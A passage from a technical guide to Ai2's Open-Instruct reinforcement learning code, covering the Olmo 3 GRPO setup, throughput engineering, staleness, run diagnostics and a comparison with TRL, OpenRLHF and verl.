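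Dividing by $N$ makes every token in the batch count equally. Averaging within each rollout first would give the tokens of long answers too little weight, as gradient accumulation can in SFT, so each token of a long wrong answer would be penalized less. Olmo 3 also drops the penalty that many GRPO implementations apply when the model drifts from its starting point. Ai2 found that training stayed stable without it.

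In a test on the 7B model, RLVR gave the best result when it started from the DPO model. The average over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and 1,000 steps of RLVR, and 74.1 after all three stages. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, but the results suggest that the time saved by skipping DPO does not justify the lower score.

### Groups without a gradient

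If all rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The objective multiplies each token's term by its advantage, so the group adds nothing to the gradient. This happens whether the rollouts are all right or all wrong. It also happens in standard GRPO, where the code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.

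If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts succeed or all fail, making the group useless for training, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $p$ = 0.9, this is 43% with eight rollouts and 19% with 16. As the model improves, it solves more prompts at such high rates, so less of each batch contributes to training.

Before training the 7B Olmo 3 model, Ai2 filtered out easy prompts. It generated eight rollouts for every prompt from the starting checkpoint and removed prompts with more than five correct answers. Ai2 did not have time to repeat this for the 32B model, so it reused the 7B model's filtered data and relied on active sampling.

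Active sampling keeps drawing new prompts until the batch has enough groups with differing rewards. If the target is 64 groups and 40% have identical rewards, simple filtering leaves about 38, while active sampling draws about 107 prompts to reach 64. The earlier method from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, generates three times the target in advance, or 192 prompts. Ai2 also found that active sampling made training much more stable. It needs more compute as the prompts become too easy. If 80% of groups have identical rewards, each batch takes 320 prompts, and it would be better to find harder ones.

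### What made the Olmo 3 runs faster

Ai2 tested which engineering changes mattered by adding them one at a time to the OLMo 2 code and running each version for two hours. The test used two nodes with eight A100s each, one for training and one for inference. Each batch had 64 prompts, with two rollouts per prompt and answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Version | Tokens per second | Gain over the previous row |
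|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 code | 881 | |
| With continuous batching | 975 | 11% |
| With better threading | 1,358 | 39% |
| With in-flight updates | 2,949 | 117% |

Continuous batching gives an engine a new prompt as soon as any rollout finishes. With static batching, the engine receives a fixed set and the finished slots stay empty until the longest rollout is done. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of 32K, so the possible waste is

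$$\frac{32{,}000 - 14{,}628}{32{,}000} \approx 54\%$$

This is an upper bound, since it assumes that every batch contains a rollout that reaches the limit.

Continuous batching alone increased speed by 11%, although eliminating 54% waste should more than double it. One reason is that Ai2's first version was slower than static batching until the team added a thread to keep each engine's queue full. The other is probably that, without in-flight updates, the engines must still finish all their current rollouts before loading new weights, so the slots empty again at every step. The gains therefore depend on one another, and a user who turns on only one of these features should not expect the figure from its row.

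Better threading also let each engine stop, load new weights and restart without waiting for the others. With in-flight updates, the engines no longer had to stop. Ai2 estimates that these updates can give a gain of up to four times, but the gain in this benchmark was a little over two times.

Full-size runs sped up by a similar amount. The first training run for Olmo 3 7B Think took about 15 days, without in-flight updates or the correction for vLLM's probabilities. Ai2 later repeated the run with the newer code and got similar performance in six days. In a related comparison, one pass over the data took 14 days on nine nodes with the old code and seven days on five nodes with the new code, a drop from 126 node-days to 35.

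The 32B model used eight nodes for training and 20 for inference. Its first run lasted about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability. Ai2 then continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 32B Think. The continuation took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the $2 an hour Ai2 uses for its own estimates. It raised the model's score on IFEval from 89.0 to 93.8 and on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, from 47.6 to 68.1.

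### Weight transfer and staleness

Because the engines work ahead, the learner always trains on rollouts from somewhat older weights. The `async_steps` option limits how far ahead they can get. According to Hugging Face, the default is 1 and production runs use 8. A higher value keeps the GPUs busy when answer lengths vary a lot, but makes the rollouts staler. Before v0.2.0, data preparation could run further ahead than the setting allowed, so an older run with `async_steps` at 1 may have trained on staler rollouts than intended.

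By default, the engines stop taking prompts when new weights are ready, finish their current rollouts and then load the weights. Each rollout therefore comes from one version of the model, but every engine has to wait for its longest rollout to finish.

With in-flight updates on, the engines keep generating while new weights arrive. The first 10,000 tokens of an answer may come from one version of the weights and the next 5,000 from another. The engine also keeps its cached intermediate results for the earlier tokens, which it computed with the old weights. Open-Instruct sends each weight tensor separately, so tokens generated during the brief period when some layers are new and others old come from a mix of weights that matches no checkpoint.

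Mixing tokens from different versions of the model in one answer is probably not a serious problem. An answer that starts just before an update will be stale by the time it finishes, whichever method the trainer uses, but with in-flight updates its later tokens come from newer weights. vLLM also records the probability of each token, so the trainer can correct for the difference token by token even when the answer comes from more than one version. Ai2's repeated 7B run reached similar performance in less than half the time.

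The evidence is weaker on accuracy than on speed. The repeated run changed several things at once, and the two-hour benchmark measured only throughput. A research group studying the algorithm may prefer to leave in-flight updates off, which is the default, so that it can tell which weights produced each answer. Ai2 fixed two bugs in v0.2.0 that could make training hang with this setting, so that group would be better off with v0.2.0 or later.

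### Limits in reinforcement learning

As of March 2026, the reinforcement learning trainer runs only on DeepSpeed. The learner can split long sequences across GPUs but not individual layers. (vLLM can split layers on the inference side.)

Open-Instruct can load mixture-of-experts models but trains them inefficiently. It splits each expert's weights across all the GPUs and has to gather them all in every forward pass, including those of experts that no token uses. Libraries with expert parallelism instead place different experts on different GPUs and send each token only to the experts selected for it. Without this, Open-Instruct loses most of the benefit of a mixture-of-experts model and is a poor choice for training large ones.

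LoRA does not work in reinforcement learning either. The settings for it exist, but Hugging Face found that the trainer never creates the LoRA weights. A 7B model therefore needs full training. The learner's model state alone takes 112 GB, so the learner needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, and the engine needs at least one more.

Ai2 has been working on a replacement for DeepSpeed. In *Add OLMo-core GRPO trainer implementation*, finbarrtimbers (2026) proposed a complete GRPO trainer with FSDP and tested it on one GPU and on several nodes. An automated reviewer warned that its checkpoints would contain only one GPU's share of the weights. Another Ai2 developer closed the proposal on 8 April without merging it. The main training module had already gone into v0.2.0 separately, so Ai2 may have decided to replace DeepSpeed in stages. DeepSpeed was probably still the only working option in April. The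 changelog should show whether later releases add the missing features.

### Warning signs during a run

The metric `other/real_batch_size_ratio` is the share of rollouts that contribute a gradient. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in a run with 512 rollouts per step, the number that train the model drops from about 410 to 154, and updates become noisier even though the configured batch size is unchanged. Harder prompts, more rollouts per prompt or active sampling can help.

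Large swings in answer length may come from a format reward, which gives points for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Suppose all five answers to a question are wrong, but one of them, 8,000 tokens long, has the right format. If the trainer adds format points to the score, the rewards are [0, 0, 0, 0, 1]. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the long wrong answer an advantage of 2, as much as a correct answer would get. Ai2 saw the length of unsuccessful answers fluctuate for this reason. By default, `grpo_fast.py` now rewards an answer only if it is both correct and in the right format. Users can keep this default by leaving `--additive_format_reward` at False, and can watch for length swings in `val/sequence_lengths`.

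The learner is normally idle for part of each step when answers are long. In one of the main Olmo 3 runs, a step took 1,000 seconds, and the learner was training for only 125 of them. Generation would have had to be eight times faster before training limited the speed of the run. If `time/training` is a small part of the step, speeding up the learner won't shorten the step, but a user can move GPUs from the learner to inference, as long as the model still fits on the learner's remaining GPUs.

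Rising staleness is harder to see because the GRPO documentation lists no metric that measures it directly. `policy/clipfrac_avg` measures how often clipping occurs, and `val/ratio_var` measures how much the probability ratios vary. If both rise while the reward stalls, lowering `async_steps` is a sensible first test. If the problem persists with `async_steps` at 1, the cause is more likely the learning rate or the gap between vLLM's probabilities and the learner's.

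## Choosing between Open-Instruct, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and who uses each

Open-Instruct's reinforcement learning trainer cannot use LoRA and handles mixture-of-experts models poorly. Three other open libraries do better in one or both areas. Hugging Face's TRL is a general collection of trainers that run from a short script. OpenRLHF combines Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed, much as Open-Instruct does, but its developers wrote it for outside users from the start. verl, which began at ByteDance, is designed for reinforcement learning on very large models.

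### What each library is for

TRL covers the most methods, more than 75 according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announcement. They range from SFT and DPO to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Hugging Face's *TRL* page names Nathan Lambert and Shengyi Huang, who also worked on Open-Instruct, among the library's authors.

Since TRL 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, the trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models and GRPO have followed semantic versioning, so a change that breaks users' code has to wait for a new major version. Hugging Face did this because Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, run on top of TRL, and renaming an option in TRL could break both. Newer methods are in a separate experimental package, where anything may change or be removed without notice. By August 2026 TRL had reached version 1.12.0.

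TRL's main GRPO trainer is synchronous, so it generates a batch, scores it and updates the weights before starting the next. An asynchronous version was still in preparation at the 1.0 release. By version 1.3.0 it was available in the experimental package, according to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous GRPO* page.

OpenRLHF can run synchronously, which is the default, or asynchronously. In synchronous mode, training and generation can take turns on the same GPUs. On the project page, the developers recommend this setup for research and for checking a recipe, and the asynchronous mode only once a user knows that training converges. A third mode lets rollouts continue through a weight update, like Open-Instruct's in-flight updates. Version 0.11.2, the newest release listed in October 2026, comes with a second training backend, Molt, which the developers say can train models with hundreds of billions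 of parameters.

verl separates the order of the work from the way each model runs. A single control process decides when to generate, score and train, as the 0.7 release blog from verl (2026) explains, while the GPUs for each task run their own parallel program. Users can therefore change the training backend without rewriting the algorithm. They can choose FSDP or Megatron, NVIDIA's library for splitting very large models across GPUs in several ways at once. By November 2026 verl was at version 0.9.1.

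### The four side by side

The entries for Open-Instruct describe it as of spring 2026. The entries for TRL, OpenRLHF and verl combine information from their project pages from August to November with Hugging Face's comparison from March.

| | Open-Instruct | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training backend | DeepSpeed; OLMo-core for newer SFT and DPO scripts | DeepSpeed or FSDP | DeepSpeed or Molt | FSDP or Megatron |
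| Large models reported | 405B for DPO, 32B for Olmo 3 RL | Example for 72B | 70B and above; hundreds of billions with Molt | 671B; a trillion with LoRA |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Load, but train inefficiently | Expert parallelism planned in March | Supported | Expert parallelism |
| LoRA in reinforcement learning | No | LoRA and QLoRA | LoRA and QLoRA | LoRA |
| Generation and training | Asynchronous | Synchronous; asynchronous trainer is experimental | Both | Both |
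| Methods | SFT, DPO, reward models, GRPO | The broadest range | SFT, DPO, reward models, PPO, GRPO and relatives | SFT, distillation, PPO, GRPO and relatives |
| Setup | Ray and vLLM for RL; many scripts assume Beaker | One script on one GPU | Ray cluster | Ray cluster and a choice of engines |
| Code licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Stability of interfaces | No guarantee | Promised for the stable trainers | Partial | Partial |

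Hugging Face rated the setup burden of its own library, TRL, as low, OpenRLHF's as high and verl's as very high. That order is plausible because only TRL can run without Ray, but Hugging Face is not a neutral judge of its own library. The comparison is also already out of date, since Hugging Face listed OpenRLHF as unable to train on images and OpenRLHF added that in April.

The reinforcement learning algorithm is a weak reason to choose Open-Instruct, because most of the Olmo 3 objective is available elsewhere. In TRL, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* guide, `scale_rewards=False` removes the division by the standard deviation and `loss_type="dapo"` weights every token equally. By default, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is off and the correction for vLLM's probabilities is on. OpenRLHF has equivalent options and can also filter out groups whose rollouts all get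 the same reward. Neither library supplies Ai2's filtered prompts, its mix of verifiers or the settings that worked for a particular model.

### A student with one GPU

TRL is the easiest choice here. A first GRPO run needs a model name, a dataset and a reward function, and with LoRA a 7B model fits on one 80 GB GPU. Full training needs 112 GB, but with LoRA the frozen 16-bit weights take 14 GB and the trainable part is small. vLLM's own copy of the model takes another 14 GB, so the run needs about 28 GB plus activations and vLLM's cache. The same experiment in Open-Instruct would need at least three 80 GB GPUs.

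Time is the bigger problem. Hugging Face's introductory example trains a model of only 0.5 billion parameters on 103,000 maths problems and takes about a day on eight GPUs. One GPU would need roughly eight days if the work scaled evenly. A student would do better to start with a few thousand problems and short answers, or with SFT or DPO, which don't generate answers during training.

Asynchronous training doesn't help on a single GPU because it needs separate GPUs for generation and training. Newer parts of TRL can also be awkward to install. Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* guide tells users to install vLLM first and then force-install a version of Transformers that conflicts with it. The basic example in the guide needs three GPUs. Its trainer records how many weight updates each sample lags behind and drops samples that are too old, a feature that any asynchronous trainer could use.

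### A group that wants to repeat or change an Ai2 recipe

Open-Instruct is the best starting point for work on Tülu 3 and the later stages of Olmo 3. For example, a group testing whether a new verifier improves Olmo 3 can change only the verifier and keep the same prompts, loss, batch construction and sampling. If the group moved to verl, a difference in the final score could come from the new verifier or from many details of the port. The group should use the commit from the original run. Olmo 3's SFT stage is in OLMo-core rather than Open-Instruct.

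Prompt wording is one of those details. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account by someone who worked on the model, stresses that training and evaluation should ask for answers in the same format, such as a final result in a LaTeX box or code in a Python block. This mattered most for the RL-Zero models, which struggled to follow formatting instructions because Ai2 trained them with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. A group could copy every number in Ai2's command and still get poor rewards because its prompt template was different.

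Repeating the full run is expensive but possible for a well-funded university group. One pass over the Olmo 3 7B reinforcement learning data took Ai2 seven days on five nodes, or 6,720 GPU-hours. At Ai2's estimate of $2 an hour, that is about $13,400, not counting failed runs and evaluation. Starting from one of Ai2's intermediate checkpoints avoids the cost of the earlier stages.

If the group's idea depends on LoRA or a mixture-of-experts model, however, the group has to switch from Open-Instruct to another library. It should first reproduce an unmodified Ai2 result in the new library so that it has a fair baseline.

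### A team training a large mixture-of-experts model

verl has the strongest record for this job. verl's project page reports training DeepSeek's 671B model and the 235B Qwen3 with the Megatron backend. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 671B model needs 10.7 TB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, or at least 135 GPUs with 80 GB each. Activations and generation come on top of that. Open-Instruct's way of handling experts would waste a great deal of time at this scale.

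LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for training. In December 2025, the company Mind Lab used verl to run GRPO with LoRA on a trillion-parameter model with 64 H800 GPUs. Full training would have needed 16 TB of memory, while the frozen weights take about 2 TB in 16-bit precision and fit within the GPUs' combined memory of about 5 TB.

Hugging Face found in its survey that verl also sends new weights to the inference engines faster than most libraries, taking about 20 milliseconds compared with 100 to 500 for the plain NCCL broadcast that Open-Instruct uses. This speed is a poor reason to choose verl for long reasoning runs, because the Olmo 3 step described earlier took 1,000 seconds, and even half a second is only 0.05% of that. Transfer time matters more when answers are short, or for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts the trainer must first collect from many GPUs.

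verl's drawbacks are its complexity and frequent changes. The release notes for version 0.8.0 list six breaking changes, including the replacement of the old FSDP and Megatron workers and a new main script for PPO. A team without an engineer to spare for this could consider OpenRLHF with Molt, which keeps a simpler workflow. Molt's developers say it handles hundreds of billions of parameters, but that is their own claim, whereas an outside company has done at least one of verl's large runs.

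### How far to trust the speed tests

OpenRLHF's developers report that it is 1.22 to 1.68 times as fast as verl. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRLHF*, measured the average time per training step on eight H200 GPUs. They compared OpenRLHF 0.8.5 with verl 0.4.0, using DAPO, three model sizes and answer limits from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They say that each headline figure is the geometric mean of the four speedups for one model size, but their step times give lower averages:

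| Model size | Reported average speedup | Average from the step times | Largest speedup at any answer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 7B | 1.42 | 1.18 | 1.56 |
| 14B | 1.68 | 1.39 | 1.56 |

The reported 14B average of 1.68 cannot be right, since OpenRLHF was never more than 1.56 times as fast as verl in a 14B test. OpenRLHF was still faster in all twelve tests, but sometimes only slightly. For the 7B model with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, a step took 226 seconds in OpenRLHF and 232 in verl. The tests also used a fixed batch of one example per GPU to avoid running out of memory, which is not how a user would tune either library for speed.

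*RLHFSpec* (2025) suggests the opposite. It describes a system built on verl that speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead. Its maximum speedup was about 3 times over OpenRLHF and 1.5 times over verl, which suggests that verl was up to twice as fast as OpenRLHF in those tests. This is only a rough estimate, because the two maxima may come from different settings. The paper attributes OpenRLHF's slower speed to the fact that it could not move model parameters out of GPU memory and so had to train with smaller batches. OpenRLHF's current documentation has options for putting both vLLM and the DeepSpeed trainer to sleep when they are idle, so this result may no longer hold.

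Hu and colleagues also found OpenRLHF 3.1 times as fast as TRL on one pass over GSM8K, taking 1,657 seconds to TRL's 5,189. Their paper predates TRL 1.0 and its asynchronous trainer. A student who saves an afternoon of setup by using TRL may not mind the extra hour, but the same ratio would be hard to accept in a run that lasts a week.

Neither study tested Open-Instruct. Ai2's own speed figures compare old and new versions of its code on A100s, in tokens per second, so they can't be compared with step times on H200s. This evidence doesn't give a good basis for ranking Open-Instruct against the other three on speed. A team choosing mainly on speed should run its own model for about 50 steps in each candidate, with realistic answer lengths, and ignore the first ten steps, as Hu and colleagues did.

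### Stars, downloads and lists of users

By GitHub stars, Open-Instruct is the smallest of the four by a wide margin:

| Library | Earlier count | Latest count found |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Instruct | 2,952 (May 2025) | 3,732 (May 2026) |
| OpenRLHF | 9,200 (end of March 2026) | 9,435 (end of April 2026) |
| TRL | | 17,800 (end of March 2026) |
| verl | 19,673 (10 March 2026) | 20,200 (end of March 2026) |

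The earlier count for Open-Instruct comes from Ecosyste.ms, and the later one for OpenRLHF comes from OpenTrain's *OpenRLHF* page. Open-Instruct gained 780 stars in about a year, while verl gained more than 500 in three weeks. But stars mostly show how many people noticed a project, and they take little effort to give.

Downloads give a very different picture. In March 2026, TRL had 3 million monthly downloads from the Python Package Index, verl had about 102,000 and OpenRLHF had 3,600. Part of TRL's lead comes from tools that install it automatically. Old packages can also keep high counts, as with torchtune, another fine-tuning library, which had 371,000 downloads a month although its last release was 11 months old. A lab that clones a repository adds nothing to the count, even if it copies the code to a hundred machines. People normally clone Open-Instruct because they need the scripts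 and often edit them, so package downloads would be a poor measure of its use.

That March, Hugging Face included Open-Instruct in its survey of 16 asynchronous libraries but left it out of its TRL 1.0 comparison of nine libraries. Size can't be the reason, because the comparison includes OAT and PipelineRL, which have only a few hundred stars each. Hugging Face wrote the survey to find engineering ideas for TRL's own asynchronous trainer, and the comparison to help people choose a library. It may not see Open-Instruct as a product for outside users.

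The projects' lists of users are limited evidence of who uses each library. verl's page names dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft Research, NVIDIA's research arm and Alibaba's Qwen team, but doesn't separate users from contributors. OpenRLHF's news section mentions that the reasoning model Magistral uses a method similar to one of OpenRLHF's algorithms, which does not mean that anyone trained Magistral with OpenRLHF. OpenRLHF also lists Ai2 as a user. This may refer to separate experiments or to borrowed ideas, since Ai2 has credited OpenRLHF for the design of an early GRPO script.

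### Use in research

Methods sections are better evidence of which library a team used, as long as the reader separates Ai2's code from its data and models. TRL can load a Tülu dataset by name, and any of the four libraries can train a Llama-based Tülu model. Citation counts mix these uses, because Ai2 asks people in the repository's instructions to cite the same paper whether they used the code or the models. A mention of the repository, or of a script such as `grpo_fast.py`, is much stronger evidence that the team used Open-Instruct.

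Ai2 is still the largest known user of Open-Instruct. *When Data is the Algorithm* is an example from outside the institute, and its SFT runs copied several Tülu 3 settings. The code suits studies of training data because a public recipe lets researchers keep everything else fixed.

verl's page shows much wider outside use, with more than 70 projects. Most concern maths, search or agents, but some bear on alignment. RM-R1, for instance, trains reward models that reason before they give a score, and another project trains critics that review code written by language models. A researcher who wants to build on one of these should use verl for the same reason that an Olmo 3 study should use Open-Instruct.

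### Are complete recipes worth the trouble?

The reason to choose Open-Instruct is that few other projects show the whole path from a base model to a finished assistant. Ai2 also released the data, evaluation code and intermediate checkpoints for *Tülu 3*, so a researcher can replace one stage and measure the effect on the final model. This is hard to do with a library that supplies only trainers.

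verl weakens this argument for reinforcement learning alone. Its users share recipes too, including the full code for DAPO, which brought a 32B Qwen model to 50 points on the AIME 2024 maths contest. Since January 2026 these recipes have had their own repository, where each one has a small file naming the version of verl it needs. Open-Instruct would benefit from the same idea, because its users often have to work out the right commit for themselves. But DAPO covers one stage on one kind of task, while Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 combine several stages and many skills.

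The argument against choosing Open-Instruct is that Ai2 writes it for its own use. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* expresses the hope that it will become "a really great piece of software for doing RL at Ai2". Outsiders have to replace the Beaker parts, keep up with the move to OLMo-core and accept that an update may break their scripts. The August 2025 figures on issues and pull requests suggest that many outsiders tried the code but few helped develop it.

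These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a result has to be comparable with Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. For a new product or an unrelated experiment, it makes more sense to read Ai2's scripts for their data mixes, learning rates and verifiers, and train in TRL, OpenRLHF or verl. The settings still need checking in the new library because some, such as Tülu 3's $\beta$ for DPO, suit only Ai2's version of the loss.
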